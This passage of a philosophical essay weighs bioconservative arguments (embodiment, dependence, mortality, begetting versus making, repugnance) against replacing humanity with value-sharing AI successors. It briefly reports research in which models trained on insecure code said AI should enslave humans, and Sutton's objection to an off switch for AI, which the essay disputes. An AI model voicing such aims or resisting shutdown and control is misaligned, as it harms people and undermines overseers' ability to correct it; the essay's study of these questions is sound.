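People also care about much besides their own survival. A woman who discovered that nothing could kill her would still mind having toothache and would still be frightened when her daughter fell ill. Jonas could reply that such concerns grew out of the struggle to stay alive. They probably did, but that makes precariousness one cause of concern, and a mind that acquired the same concern in another way would be no worse. Di Paolo asks whether all animal values, including sex and the care of offspring, ultimately derive from metabolism, and notes that Jonas does not settle the question. He also leaves open whether an artificial system could have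 purposes of its own without metabolising.

By stipulation, the value-sharing successor is conscious and cares about things. If Jonas is right, it can't be built from ordinary computer hardware and would have to be something that keeps itself alive. But his theory gives no reason to prefer a human being to a successor that does care, because it is about what a mind needs in order to have values at all, and herring meet that requirement as well as people do. Shannon Vallor (2024) writes in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that present AI tools are "dark inside", with no capacity for pain, joy, fear or love. This is a good reason not to hand the world over to such tools, but it does not apply to a machine that has those feelings.

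### Giving and receiving care

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre complained in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) that moral philosophers usually write as if their readers had always been healthy adults. When these philosophers discuss sick or disabled people, they write about "them", people whom "we" may have a duty to help. Yet everyone begins as an infant who would die without care, most people are ill or disabled at some time, and many are helpless again before they die. People learn to think for themselves only because parents and teachers work for years without knowing what, if anything, they will get back.

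MacIntyre concludes that people need what he calls the virtues of acknowledged dependence. One is generosity in proportion to need, including towards those who can never repay it. Another is the ability to receive help with gratitude and without resentment. He contrasts this with Aristotle's great-souled man, who is ashamed to accept benefits and prefers to forget them. MacIntyre thinks this man suffers from an illusion of self-sufficiency.

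O. Carter Snead, a law professor at Notre Dame who had been general counsel to Kass's bioethics council, applied these ideas to American law in *What It Means to Be Human* (2020). He argues that the law on abortion, assisted reproduction and the end of life treats a person as a will with its own plans and leaves out the body. In his view, embodied people survive only because others give to them without calculating the return, and they owe the same to others. His complaint would apply even more strongly to Moravec's view that a person is a pattern.

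Shannon Vallor argued in a Vox interview (*Shannon Vallor says AI does present an existential risk*, 2024) that morality belongs to a particular kind of social, vulnerable animal. If she is right, it is a mistake to hope that a machine without that vulnerability would be better at morality than people.

Part of the argument is that dependence helps to produce good traits. Children become kind partly because adults are kind to them when they are small and helpless. But if a machine became kind by another route, its kindness would still be real. Another part of the argument is that some goods cannot exist without need. Nobody can nurse a friend who is never ill, and a man who could always feed himself cannot be grateful to his sister for feeding him when he couldn't. Minds that needed nothing from each other might all be disposed to help, but they would have no chance to help each other.

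It is harder to say whether the town has lost anything, and disability scholars disagree about a closely related question. Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, in "The Case for Conserving Disability" (2012), argues that disability is a source of knowledge, stories and moral relationships that a world without it would lose. Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, makes dependence and the work of caring central to her account of justice. But the British writer Jenny Morris has objected that talk of "care" casts disabled people as passive recipients of other people's kindness. The independent living movement wanted disabled people to control the help they used. On that view, praising dependence because it brings out generosity treats disabled people as a means of improving everyone else's character.

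Susan Wendell, a philosopher who became chronically ill in the middle of her career, wrote in *The Rejected Body* (1996) that she would gladly accept a cure but could not wish she had never fallen ill, because the illness had made her a person she was glad to be. These attitudes are consistent, since she can value the life she has led, including the part illness played in it, and still want the illness to stop.

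### Would an endless life be worth living?

Bernard Williams's essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about a woman, Elina Makropulos, whose elixir has kept her at 42 for three hundred years. She is bored, cold and indifferent to everything. In the end she refuses to take more of it and dies.

Williams explained Elina's state by distinguishing two sorts of desire. A woman may want a comfortable bed tonight, assuming she will be alive. She may also want to finish her book or see her children grow up, and these desires give her a reason to be alive. Williams called them categorical desires and thought that a life without them is pointless. Tanyi (2013) sets out the rest of the argument as a dilemma about character. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could make sense to a woman of that character will eventually have happened to her. If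 her character keeps changing, Williams doubted that she could now look forward to the later life as hers, since the later woman's aims might have nothing to do with her own.

Several philosophers have replied that many pleasures can be repeated. Music, good company and sex do not obviously lose their appeal if they are spaced out. Tsuruta, in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered*, also concludes that an immortal life can be desirable. Even if Williams was right about everyone, his argument would not make death good in itself. He thought that death is an evil for anyone who still has categorical desires, so at most he showed that death would be a welcome release once those desires had gone. A machine in the same condition would need the same release, but it could switch itself off without having to grow old.

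In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler tried to salvage part of Williams's argument. As the legal philosopher John Danaher explains in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Scheffler objected that the argument is not really about immortality. Elina got bored after 342 years, which is still a finite time, so the threat of boredom, if there is one, applies to any very long life.

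Scheffler argues that valuing, as we know it, depends partly on limits. A human life has stages, and part of the point of being a good parent or starting a career comes from the stage at which people usually do it. Ideas such as health, safety and success get much of their meaning from the possibility of illness, danger and loss. Above all, people don't have enough time for everything, so they have to decide what deserves it. Someone who could be a doctor for a thousand years, then a cellist, then a farmer, would never have to give up one for another. Scheffler doubts that such a being would value things in the sense we understand.

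This claim concerns a necessary part of valuing, so it could support final value. But tying all scarcity to death seems to me an overstatement.

 

Time can be scarce for reasons other than death. Someone who lived forever would still have to choose between two friends' weddings held on the same afternoon, and a daughter is six for only one year, however long her father lives. Scheffler's point also applies only to a life that never ends, and no artificial mind will have one, since hardware fails and stars burn out. He could reply that a limit a million years away wouldn't make anyone feel short of time. That is plausible, but then the value comes from having a limit near enough to feel, and his argument doesn't show that this limit must be the human lifespan.

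### Kass and Jonas on the blessing of mortality

Kass defends the fact that a full human life has a built-in end in *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, a First Things essay adapted from a lecture he gave in Jerusalem in 2000. He says there is no virtue in the death of a child or a young adult, or in any particular death. He means his case to rest on reason alone, unlike the passages on human limits in Pope Leo XIV's encyclical.

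Kass lists four benefits of mortality. It keeps people interested in their lives, and he doubts that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25 per cent more tennis. It makes people serious, because knowing that time is short pushes them to do something worthwhile with it. It deepens their love of beautiful things and of one another. It also makes nobility possible, because only someone who can die can sacrifice her life. He observes that Homer's gods live rather frivolous lives, which they spend watching mortals, and that Odysseus turns down immortality with the nymph Calypso to go home to Penelope.

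The first two benefits are effects of having a deadline. Kass says "many people" need that spur, but he concedes that the desire to understand doesn't depend on it, and perhaps the best friendships don't either. A successor with that desire would therefore not need to be mortal to take its life seriously. It is less clear whether beauty and love depend on mortality. Knowing that a parent is old may make a son visit more often and pay more attention, but people also love their children intensely without dwelling on the fact that the children will die.

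Kass's best example is nobility, because it involves risk. He writes that "the immortals cannot be noble", which may well be true of beings that nothing could harm. But nobility requires only that a person can die. A woman who never aged could still drown while rescuing a stranger, and she would lose centuries of life where the rest of us would lose decades. So the argument supports the value of vulnerability, but not of a fixed lifespan.

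Jonas distinguishes the constant possibility of death from its certainty more carefully than Kass does. In his lecture, Jonas calls the possibility the burden of mortality and the certainty its blessing. The blessing depends on what Hannah Arendt called natality, the fact that new people keep arriving and see the world for the first time. He argues that the old are settled in their answers and habits, and that if they never died there would be little room for anyone new.

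Jonas thinks death is also good for the old themselves. A brain can hold only so much, so a person who lived indefinitely would either lose her past, and with it her identity, or live in the past and have no real present. Jonas, then 87, used himself as an example. He could still be moved by the paintings and poems he had grown old with, but contemporary art was foreign to him, and he found it reassuring that this estrangement would not last forever.

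Nobody can see the sea for the first time twice, which is some reason to value newcomers. But having newcomers requires births, and it requires deaths only where space is short. Machines might not share the brain's limit on memory. Most of the blessing Jonas sees in mortality is therefore instrumental, and successors who kept creating young minds could have much of it.

### The dragon

Bostrom attacked this way of thinking in *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005). A dragon demands ten thousand people every evening, and later a hundred thousand. The kingdom sends its old people by train, and after some centuries nearly everyone has got used to it. When engineers propose to build a missile, the king's adviser on morality objects that the finitude of life is "a blessing for every individual, whether he knows it or not", a line nearly identical to one in Kass's essay. A small boy answers that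 he wants his granny back. Twelve years later the missile kills the dragon, and the king is distraught that they did not start sooner.

In "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", Bostrom says that our situation with ageing is morally the same as the kingdom's with the dragon. The fable shows how easily people mistake resignation for wisdom. The kingdom's habits of consolation made sense while the dragon was invincible, but they became harmful once somebody could kill it. The fable also suggests that a limit can be a necessary part of a real good and still not be worth keeping. The warriors who attacked the dragon could not have shown that kind of bravery without it, but nobody would have spared the dragon to make such bravery possible.

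Kass would not accept the comparison between ageing and the dragon. The dragon comes from outside and takes people who are still vigorous, whereas ageing shapes a life from within and gives it a beginning, middle and end. Treating the two as morally alike assumes that this shape has no value, which is the point in dispute. Kass can also agree with the boy that losing a grandmother is terrible, because he never denied it.

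A related charge is that bioconservatives treat suffering as good. If vulnerability is valuable, it seems that doctors should leave some of it in place. Kass and Jonas both reject this conclusion, and Jonas says that civilisation has a duty to fight premature death from hunger, disease and war. They can consistently reject it and still value vulnerability. A game of chess would be pointless if nobody could lose, yet each player rightly tries not to lose. Similarly, a person may think it good to live a life in which illness is possible and still want every illness treated.

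The chess comparison has limits, however. Finding a way never to lose would spoil the game, but finding a way to prevent every cancer would be a great achievement, and hardly anyone would mourn the courage that patients no longer had occasion to show. This is strong evidence against the view that vulnerability is good in itself. It is still compatible with the view that some vulnerability is a necessary part of courage, care and gratitude, and that a life with none at all would be poorer.

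### A machine that can die

Suppose this more modest view is correct, and imagine an artificial agent with a body about as delicate as a person's. It has to find its own energy and continually replace its worn parts, and if it stops for more than a few minutes, its mind breaks down for good. Nobody can copy or restart it. It began with almost no abilities, and older agents spent years looking after and teaching it. It has friends it would hate to lose. Its materials decay, so it will die after about eighty years whatever it does, and it knows this. In every other respect it is a value-sharing successor.

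This agent always has something to lose, as Jonas requires. It has received care that it can never fully return, and it will need care again when it is old. It has to choose between medicine and the cello. If it goes into a burning building to pull out a friend, it risks the only life it has.

The arguments from embodiment, dependence and mortality, so far as they succeed, also apply to a machine that is vulnerable in these ways. They support valuing vulnerable beings over invulnerable ones, whether or not the vulnerable ones are human. They would even support valuing such a machine over a human being whom medicine had made ageless and nearly indestructible.

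A bioconservative might say that only human vulnerability, with its human forms of hunger, childhood and old age, gives life this value. But then vulnerability alone doesn't explain the value, and she has to say what the human form adds. She may simply be attached to it, as people are to an heirloom, but that is a different kind of reason for preserving it.

The arguments still have some force against the successors people actually propose. A mind with a thousand backup copies risks very little by entering a burning building. If some of the best things in human life require risk and need, a successionist must either give up those things or build fragile successors, which would lack some of the durability that made them seem worth building.

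### Fragility by choice

Some people will feel that the mortal machine is a fake because its fragility is optional. A wealthy student who lives on very little for a year, with her parents' money in reserve, does not find out what it is like to be poor. An agent that could order a stronger body whenever it liked would be in the same position. First Things' *Extreme Prolongevity or the Dilemma of Vampires* (2009) raises this doubt about people. It follows Kass in holding that slow and inevitable decline is what reconciles people to death, and it questions whether anyone could accept annihilation, or firmly decide to die, if science made death avoidable.

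The objection is a good one against a machine that can opt out of its fragility, but the agent in the example can't. Its makers chose not to give it a tougher body before it existed. Similarly, if the student's parents had deliberately given away all their money before she was born, she would still be poor. Human fragility could also become optional. If medicine ever learns to prevent ageing, people who still die of old age will have chosen to, and the machine's mortality will be less optional than theirs.

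The remaining objection is that somebody chose the machine's limits, unlike ours. That difference in origin doesn't make the agent's need, risk and grief any less real, but it raises the question of whether its makers did something wrong. If mortality were good in itself, they would have done the agent a favour by giving it a body that decays. Most people would call that cruel if a sturdier body was available. A defender of mortality can reply that living well within a limit doesn't justify imposing it on somebody else, just as one can admire the courage of refugees without wanting there to be more refugees. But parents also bring mortal children into the world, though so far they have had no alternative. If they ever do, a bioconservative will have to explain why it is right to withhold the sturdier body from a child but cruel to withhold it from a machine.

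## Does it matter that children are begotten and AI successors are made?

Unlike the makers of a machine, parents mostly don't choose what their children will be like. A couple may hope for a patient, musical daughter and get a restless one who likes football. Some bioconservatives think this lack of control is among the things most worth keeping in human life. They developed this idea while arguing against genetic design, but it seems to apply even more directly to artificial minds, which would exist only because somebody decided to build them.

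### The drive to mastery

In *The Case against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) quotes the theologian William F. May, who said that parenthood teaches an "openness to the unbidden". People choose their friends and spouses partly for their qualities, but they have to love their children without having chosen them. May distinguished accepting love, which affirms a child as she is, from transforming love, which tries to make her life go better. Parents need both, because a child drifts if they only accept her, and they end up rejecting her if they only try to improve her. Sandel fears that genetic design would let transforming love dominate. He doesn't object to medicine, because healing a child lets her natural abilities develop.

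Michael Sandel objects to parents' wish for mastery over their children's traits, though he doesn't claim that design takes away the child's freedom. He thinks a society that indulged this wish would lose the humility that comes from caring deeply about something one can't control. Parents would also have to answer for traits that used to be luck. He expects solidarity to weaken too, because people who know they were lucky in their talents have a reason to share what they earn with the less lucky, while people who thought of themselves as self-made would regard the poor as unfit.

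Frances Kamm, an American moral philosopher, replied that there is often nothing wrong with wanting mastery. Kurtulmuş (2018) explains in *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel's The Case Against Perfection* that Kamm distinguished between wanting it as a means, as one goal among others, and as an only goal. A mother who wants control over her son's genes so that he will be healthy still values his health, which is something outside her own will. A man who enjoys mastery for its own sake can still be delighted by good things he did nothing to bring about. Even somebody who wants nothing else may be doing nothing wrong. Kamm gives the example of a scientist who looks for a cure for congenital blindness purely to conquer nature, and whom nobody should stop even though he isn't admirable.

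Sandel answered that he was worried about enhancement as a "habit of mind and way of being" that would wear away practices such as unconditional parental love, and that he wasn't judging individual motives. This is a better version of the argument, but it depends on a prediction about what people would become. Kurtulmuş, citing Buchanan, doubts the prediction because luck would survive perfect genetic control. Two equally gifted people could still have very different lives. Sandel's argument about solidarity also has a gap. A woman whose parents chose her musical talent did as little to earn it as a woman who got hers by chance, so she has just as much reason to share.

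Kahane (2011), in *Mastery Without Mystery*, adds that Sandel confuses mastery with wilfulness, the refusal to accept any limit. A violinist who masters her instrument is aware every day of how much it resists her. Kahane also thinks that humility before chance makes sense only if God is behind it; otherwise, parents who leave a child's traits to luck are leaving them to a process with no purpose. And people already control reproduction to some extent by choosing their partners and using contraception.

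Kahane's objection succeeds against the idea that unchosen traits are literally gifts, but it is weaker against May's observation about parents. Learning to love a child whose traits one didn't choose may be good for people whether or not the child is a gift from anyone.

### Habermas and the second author

In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas (2003) looks at design from the point of view of the person designed, because he wants an argument that doesn't rely on a sacred natural order. Suppose Anna, who wants to be a vet, learns at sixteen that her parents selected the genes for her perfect pitch. Her talent now carries an expectation that she can't dispute. A child whose parents push her towards music by praising and nagging her can argue back, if only years later, but Anna can't change her genes by arguing.

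Habermas fears that Anna would no longer see herself as the "undivided author" of her life, and that she would not be her parents' equal. Children normally outgrow their dependence, but Anna can never change places with the people who designed her. Like Jonas, he draws on Arendt's idea of natality. He suggests that people feel free to begin things partly because nobody controlled their own beginning. He makes an exception for preventing severe disease, since doctors can reasonably assume that the patient would have agreed.

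Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, thinks critics who accuse Habermas of genetic determinism misread him as making an empirical claim about causes and effects. His argument doesn't depend on genes having strong effects. If the procedure had failed and Anna were tone-deaf, she would still know what her parents had meant her to be. Habermas is tentative about how much this knowledge would hurt, and asks why people shouldn't get used to it and shrug it off.

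The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy asked Habermas a harder question: why should it matter to a person's moral standing whether her genes came from chance or from somebody's preferences? He replied that the harm would be to how she saw herself, and that he wasn't predicting that other people would look down on her. But if Anna's standing is intact and she is free to become a vet, she is mistaken to think of herself as a lesser author of her life, and a good friend could tell her so, since none of us chose our own starting point.

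Buchanan and the British bioethicist John Harris both compare genetic design with ordinary upbringing. Parents feed their children well and seek good schools partly to make them healthier and cleverer, and Harris asks why the same aim should become wrong when the means is genetic. Upbringing can also be hard to undo. A father who puts his four-year-old son through hours of tennis drill, long before the boy can agree or refuse, may shape the rest of his son's life.

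Habermas says that if early drilling really is irreversible, it deserves the same criticism as genetic design and can't excuse it. That is fair, but it means the fault lies in forcing a narrow future on a child by any means, so a gene that widened her choices would escape the criticism. Habermas answers that parents can't know which abilities will widen her choices, since even an excellent memory is a curse to somebody who needs to forget. But parents can't be sure which schools will widen her choices either.

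The German philosopher Robert Spaemann gives another explanation of the difference between upbringing and design. He argues that upbringing presupposes a child who already has a genetic character of her own, and that the future is what she makes of it. The tennis father is training a boy who already has traits of his own and may hate tennis.

### What we make is at our disposal

In 1983, the Anglican theologian Oliver O'Donovan gave the lectures that became *Begotten or Made?*. The title comes from the Nicene Creed's description of the Son of God, but he applies the contrast to human beings too. Mars Hill Audio's *Against hacking babies* quotes the central passages. He argues that what we beget shares our nature and so can be our companion and equal, while what we make comes from our plans, and "man's will is the law of its being". A carpenter doesn't wrong a table by sawing it up for firewood,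 because it exists for his purposes. O'Donovan thinks that a technological society comes to see every activity as a kind of making, even having children. He values chance in conception because it requires a couple to stop directing events.

His best-known sentence on the subject is that "when we start making human beings we necessarily stop loving them". According to Mere Orthodoxy, a Christian magazine, the context is the production of embryos for research. The claim is much more plausible there, because a laboratory that creates embryos in order to use them up is not treating them as anybody's children. It is false of families who use in vitro fertilisation. Parents have had more than ten million children this way, and when the psychologist Susan Golombok and her colleagues compared such families with others in 1995, they found that the quality of parenting was, if anything, higher. The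 technique may be identical in the two cases, so the difference between making and begetting seems to be largely one of purpose.

"At our disposal" is also ambiguous. It may mean that people tend to treat what they make as theirs to use, which is often true. Or it may mean that they are entitled to do so, which can't be right when the thing made has interests of its own. If a scientist assembled a living girl from raw chemicals, he would have no right to dispose of her. O'Donovan would surely agree, because he thinks making embryos for research is a crime against them. He could say that the girl deserves our fellowship because she is human, however she began, but then her origin makes no difference to how we may treat her.

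### How a language model gets its character

Developers build present AI systems without a complete blueprint. To make a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, they gather an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and filter out what they don't want. They set an objective, which at this stage is to predict the next fragment of text. A program then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, a little at a time, to improve its predictions. Nobody writes these numbers by hand or can fully explain what they do.

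At this point the model can continue a text in the voice of many different characters, good or bad. Developers then train it further towards a single character. They describe the behaviour they want, sometimes with reasons, and have people or other models score its answers. The program adjusts the numbers again to make high-scoring answers more likely. The developers test the resulting versions, retrain or discard the ones that behave badly, and release one.

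Most of these steps fit O'Donovan's idea of making. The developers choose the data, set the objective, decide what to reward and discard what doesn't suit them. But they don't specify the result in detail, and it can surprise them. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on thousands of examples of insecure computer code. Some of the models then answered unrelated questions by saying that AI should enslave humans, though nobody had trained them to say this. In this respect, training is more like breeding dogs than building tables, because a breeder picks the parents and chooses which puppies to keep but doesn't design their organs.

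The text a model is trained on is also a kind of inheritance. Millions of people wrote it for their own reasons, in recipes, arguments and letters of condolence, and the model gets its language from them. O'Donovan contrasts what comes from a parent's being with what comes from a maker's will. A model that learns language from human writing is shaped by what humans are as well as by what its developers want. Because it has no human body or ancestors, this is closer to what a foundling gets from the town that raises her than to begetting.

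Sandel's argument still applies to AI training, even though training produces much that is unbidden, because being surprised is not the same as being open to what comes. A man who keeps drawing cards until he gets an ace is often surprised, but he never accepts a card he doesn't want. The argument fits the wish for successors even better. Someone who finds humanity slow and quarrelsome and proposes to replace it with something better has carried transforming love as far as it can go.

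This is a serious criticism of the attitude, but Kamm's distinctions still apply. A successionist might want artificial minds only because they would suffer less, and have no interest in mastery for its own sake. The growth of responsibility is not an objection in this case either, because if a company builds a mind that lies, most people would want to hold the company responsible.

Habermas's contrast between upbringing and programming is harder to apply. Scoring a model's answers looks somewhat like correcting a child, especially when the developers also give it reasons. But training adjusts the model's parameters according to the scores, whether or not the model has a good reply to those reasons. The model also lacks anything like the character that Spaemann's child brings to her education, because any character it has before the scoring starts came from earlier training.

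Habermas imagines an extreme case in which a designer determines a person's whole biological identity, as in the creation of a Golem, the clay man of Jewish legend. Anna can say that she would still have been herself without perfect pitch, and can resent the change, while the Golem has no earlier or independent self from which to object. Habermas admits this, but says other people could still criticise the maker on its behalf. An artificial successor would be much closer to the Golem than to Anna.

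### Are AIs our children?

Sutton prefers to compare AIs with children. In the interview that Slashdot quotes, he asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing, and complains that people assume they should be able to control AI. Moravec made the same comparison in the title of *Mind Children*, and expected the machines to leave and seek their fortunes while humanity faded away like an aged parent. On this view, AIs replacing humans is no more sinister than children succeeding their parents.

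Sutton is right that it would be terrible to switch off a conscious being for misbehaving, and that having built it would be no excuse. But if AIs really are like children, as his comparison suggests, the first thing to object to is how developers produce them. Developers train many versions of a model, keep the best behaved, delete the others, and charge for the use of the one they keep. No decent parent would treat children this way. The comparison also doesn't rule out control, since parents control small children all day and societies lock up dangerous adults whose parents love them.

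Parents also commit themselves in a way that developers don't. The theologian Gilbert Meilaender, quoting the poet Madeleine L'Engle, writes in Commonweal of taking "the risk of birth". A mother accepts that risk before she knows whether her child will be clever, difficult or ill, and she can't exchange him afterwards. She was a child once, and may need her son's help when she is old. She also expects to lose control over him, and would worry if that didn't happen. A developer commits to a project, but commits to a particular version of a model only after it has passed its tests.

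The difference here is not biological. Adoptive parents have not begotten their child, but they are fully his parents because they have taken responsibility for him and stick to it. A laboratory could similarly create one mind, bring it up patiently, refuse to discard it when it was disappointing, and eventually let it go. Sutton's comparison would then be a good one, although the laboratory would not earn much money this way.

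Even if the comparison between children and AI successors held, it would not support succession. Although parents owe a great deal to the children they have, they owe nothing to children they never conceive, so the comparison gives nobody a reason to create AIs. It doesn't give humans a reason to make way for them either. Parents leave their house to their children because they are going to die, not because the children would make better use of it. If a son told his healthy parents to move out because he would make better use of the house, they would be right to refuse. Humanity may die out one day, but it has no natural old age that obliges it to give up its place to a successor.

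Parents may also be the people least likely to find the comparison between children and AI successors attractive. Lanier has heard the "crazy" idea at AI conferences that having children makes people too committed to the human species.

### The successor as the wronged party

Even if it is wrong to make a mind to order, it does not follow that the mind has a lower standing. If a couple conceive a child only to qualify for a larger flat, people blame the couple and do not think the child is worth less than other children. Habermas's argument depends on designed people having equal standing. He objects to designing a person because she is entitled to be the author of her life and her designer's equal. If designed people had a lower standing, design would not deprive them of anything they were entitled to. Applied to an AI successor that shares our values, his argument implies that the successor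 is the one wronged.

The developers can reply that the successor would otherwise never have existed. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, called this the non-identity problem. If Anna's parents had altered an embryo that already existed, she could compare her life with the one she would have had. If they had chosen one embryo out of ten, the alternative to Anna would have been a different child. As long as her life is worth living, it is hard to say how the choice has harmed her. A successor that owes its whole character to its training is in the same position.

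But people can wrong somebody without making her worse off. In 1982 the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who agree to conceive a child and give it to a rich man as a slave, so they can buy a yacht. The child's life will be worth living, and without the contract the child would not exist. Most people still think the couple do something terrible to the child. The case is uncomfortably similar to building a conscious mind in order to sell its work.

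The value-sharing successor need not be a slave, though. Its makers might free it at once and leave it the Earth. It might say it was glad to exist and bore them no grudge, but they could have trained it to say so, or even to feel it. If Anna's parents had been able to give her a grateful temperament along with perfect pitch, her thanks would be very weak evidence that they had treated her fairly. Habermas judges an intervention by whether the person affected would consent, and that test is useless if the designers have also determined whether that person consents.

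A defender of AI development can reply that nobody chooses their first desires. Humans, for example, are attached to life because of evolution. But natural selection has no interests, whereas a company may profit from a contented product. This difference counts against developers who shape a mind for their own convenience, but much less against those who give it wide interests and the power to change its own character. Habermas says that his argument no longer applies if the person can painlessly undo what her designers did, and an artificial mind might be able to do this more easily than any human. It would have to judge the changes by values it got from its training, but people who reject part of their upbringing also use standards they learned as children.

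The arguments about design therefore give us some reason not to create successors, though good enough results might outweigh it. Once the successors exist, these arguments don't justify preferring humans to them. Similarly, if parents wrong a daughter by the way they bring her into the world, that wrong doesn't justify disinheriting her.

A bioconservative might still say that an unchosen origin is good in itself, and that a world without begetting would lack it. But AI successors might have unchosen origins too. Two artificial minds could combine parts of themselves at random and bring up whatever resulted, without testing it first or discarding it if it disappointed them. Their child's origin would be less chosen than that of a human whose parents had selected her genes. O'Donovan could reply that the machines' child doesn't share our nature, but begetting doesn't require human nature,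 since horses beget foals.

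## Is revulsion at the replacement of humanity evidence that it would be wrong?

A person may find no mistake in the successionist's argument, and agree that the successors would be conscious, kind and glad to exist, yet still feel sick at the thought of an Earth without people. Many people felt a similar revulsion at human cloning in the 1990s, and Kass argued that such a feeling can be evidence that a practice is wrong.

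### Kass's claim

Kass's *The Wisdom of Repugnance* called for a ban on cloning human beings in 1997, a few months after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep. He thinks that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". This claim is narrower than the view that anything disgusting is wrong, which his critics sometimes write as if he held. He says that "revulsion is not an argument", and he admits that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them, though he adds that this isn't always for the better.

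Kass's examples include consensual father-daughter incest, sex with animals, cannibalism and the mutilation of corpses. Most people are sure these things are wrong, but many would struggle to explain why. Kass thinks this inability to explain doesn't make their horror suspect. He is more suspicious of anyone who thinks the genetic risks of inbreeding fully explain why incest is wrong.

He puts cloning in the same group, and says that widespread horror at it is "prima facie evidence of foulness and violation". On this view, the horror counts against cloning unless those who dismiss it as timidity or superstition can show that it is mistaken.

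Kass doesn't rely on the feeling alone. He says people can put part of its wisdom into words, and he spends much of the essay doing so. He argues, for example, that cloning would be an unethical experiment on the child and would confuse family relationships. When a friend asked him whether people who had always reproduced asexually would have to defend that as natural if somebody invented sex, Kass argued that human life, and even the higher forms of animal life, could not have existed without sex.

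Kass moves too quickly from horrors that nearly everybody shares to cloning, a step that the economist Michael Giberson sets out and questions in *Repugnance, Outrage, and Other Moral Excuses*. Kass's examples show that a person can be right to condemn something without being able to justify it fully. They don't show that a new feeling of horror is right, and Kass gives no clear way to recognise the crucial cases in which it is. If people already know that something is precious, that knowledge justifies their horror when somebody threatens it. If they learn that it is precious only through the horror, they need some way to tell whether the horror is mistaken.

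### Midgley's more cautious defence

The British philosopher Mary Midgley gave such feelings a smaller role. In *Biotechnology and Monstrosity* (2000), she argued that gut repugnance sometimes rests on legitimate objections, which people can in time spell out, weigh, and accept or reject. She thought it was a mistake to dismiss repugnance at the outset as "mere feeling".

Midgley denied that reason and feeling are opposed, because feelings usually contain thoughts. When Montaigne expressed disgust at judicial torture in the sixteenth century, most people regarded torture as normal. His disgust contained the thought that inflicting needless suffering is monstrous, and others gradually came to agree. But Midgley also recognised that disgust can come from unfamiliarity or chance associations, as with some people's horror of cats. Eckl, an animal ethicist, has since used her view to ask what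 disgust can contribute to judgements about breeding farm animals.

Kass thinks repugnance can keep some authority after the arguments run out, while Midgley thinks we should take it seriously but may end up rejecting it. Someone horrified by AI succession might find, on reflection, that he is imagining a few companies deciding the matter for everyone. That is a good objection to how the decision is made, but not to replacement itself, since it would apply just as well if the companies were choosing a new world currency.

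### The record of disgust

In 1958, only 4 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriages between Black and white people, but by 2021, 94 per cent did. Many opponents had found these marriages sickening and unnatural, and would have called this a crucial case. Darwinian Conservatism's *The Yuck Factor and the Evolution of Moral Disgust* (2009) reports the same objection to Kass, using racism and anti-Semitism as examples.

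Kass can reply that he never called repugnance infallible, and that people are right to rely on eyesight, which isn't infallible either. But people can check what they see by touching it or asking somebody else to look. A white Virginian repelled by interracial marriage in 1958 could not have checked his revulsion by asking his neighbours, because they felt the same way. He would have had to ask what harm the marriages did, and listen to the couples.

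The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust begins as a reaction to excrement, blood and decay, which remind people that they are animals and will die. People then project disgusting qualities onto groups they want to keep at a distance. Anti-Semites described Jews as slimy or verminous, and upper-caste Hindus refused food that "untouchables" had handled. Nussbaum thinks indignation is a better guide to law than disgust, because an indignant person claims that somebody has done harm, and others can examine that claim.

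If Nussbaum is right, it is awkward for bioconservatives to appeal to disgust, because people are most disgusted by the needy, mortal body that bioconservatives want to preserve, while a clean machine has nothing in it that rots. But horror at the end of humanity may not be disgust. A woman who imagines the last school closing for lack of children might feel dread or grief without nausea. Kass uses "repugnance", "revulsion" and "horror" more or less interchangeably, so an objection to disgust may not apply to everything he means.

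Daniel Kelly, another American philosopher, gives an evolutionary account of disgust in *Yuck!* (2011). He argues that human disgust combines two older systems, one that protected people from poisonous food and one that kept them away from parasites and disease. Both are oversensitive, because throwing away a good meal does much less harm than eating a poisonous one. Later, Kelly says, disgust also came to enforce social rules and mark the boundaries between groups, and it remained oversensitive in these roles. He concludes that people's disgust at something is no reason to think it wrong. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, describes a similar attack on Kass by the Finnish scholar Jussi Niemelä.

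### The debunking argument

Applied to AI succession, this line of criticism becomes what philosophers call a debunking argument:

1. Revulsion at the replacement of humanity comes from mechanisms that evolved to keep people away from disease and outsiders.
2. Those mechanisms would produce the revulsion whether or not replacement was wrong.
3. A feeling that would arise whether or not something was wrong is no evidence that it is wrong.
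4. So this revulsion is no evidence that replacing humanity would be wrong.

Replacing humanity could still be wrong even if our revulsion is no evidence that it is. Similarly, a reading of 39 degrees from a thermometer that always reads 39 is no evidence that a child has a fever, but she may still have one.

The usual reply is that if revulsion can be dismissed because it evolved, so can too much else. Natural selection also gave people their love of their children and their hatred of pain, and it would have done so whether or not pain was really bad. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolution threatens all our moral judgements in this way, if they are supposed to describe facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. This is a problem for successionists because their own argument begins with the claim that conscious experience and welfare matter, and they have no proof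 of it that doesn't rest on intuition.

But a critic can distrust disgust and still trust moral intuition in general, just as a jury should discount the evidence of a witness who has often picked out innocent people without discounting everyone else's. Bryan Caplan, for example, is an economist who thinks that moral theories should begin with intuitions about simple, concrete cases, but he questioned Kass in a post for Econlib (2009).

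The selective argument depends much more on its first premise. It requires psychological evidence that revulsion at replacement comes from disgust, rather than from concern for the people who would die or love of what would disappear.

### Does disgust make people judge more harshly?

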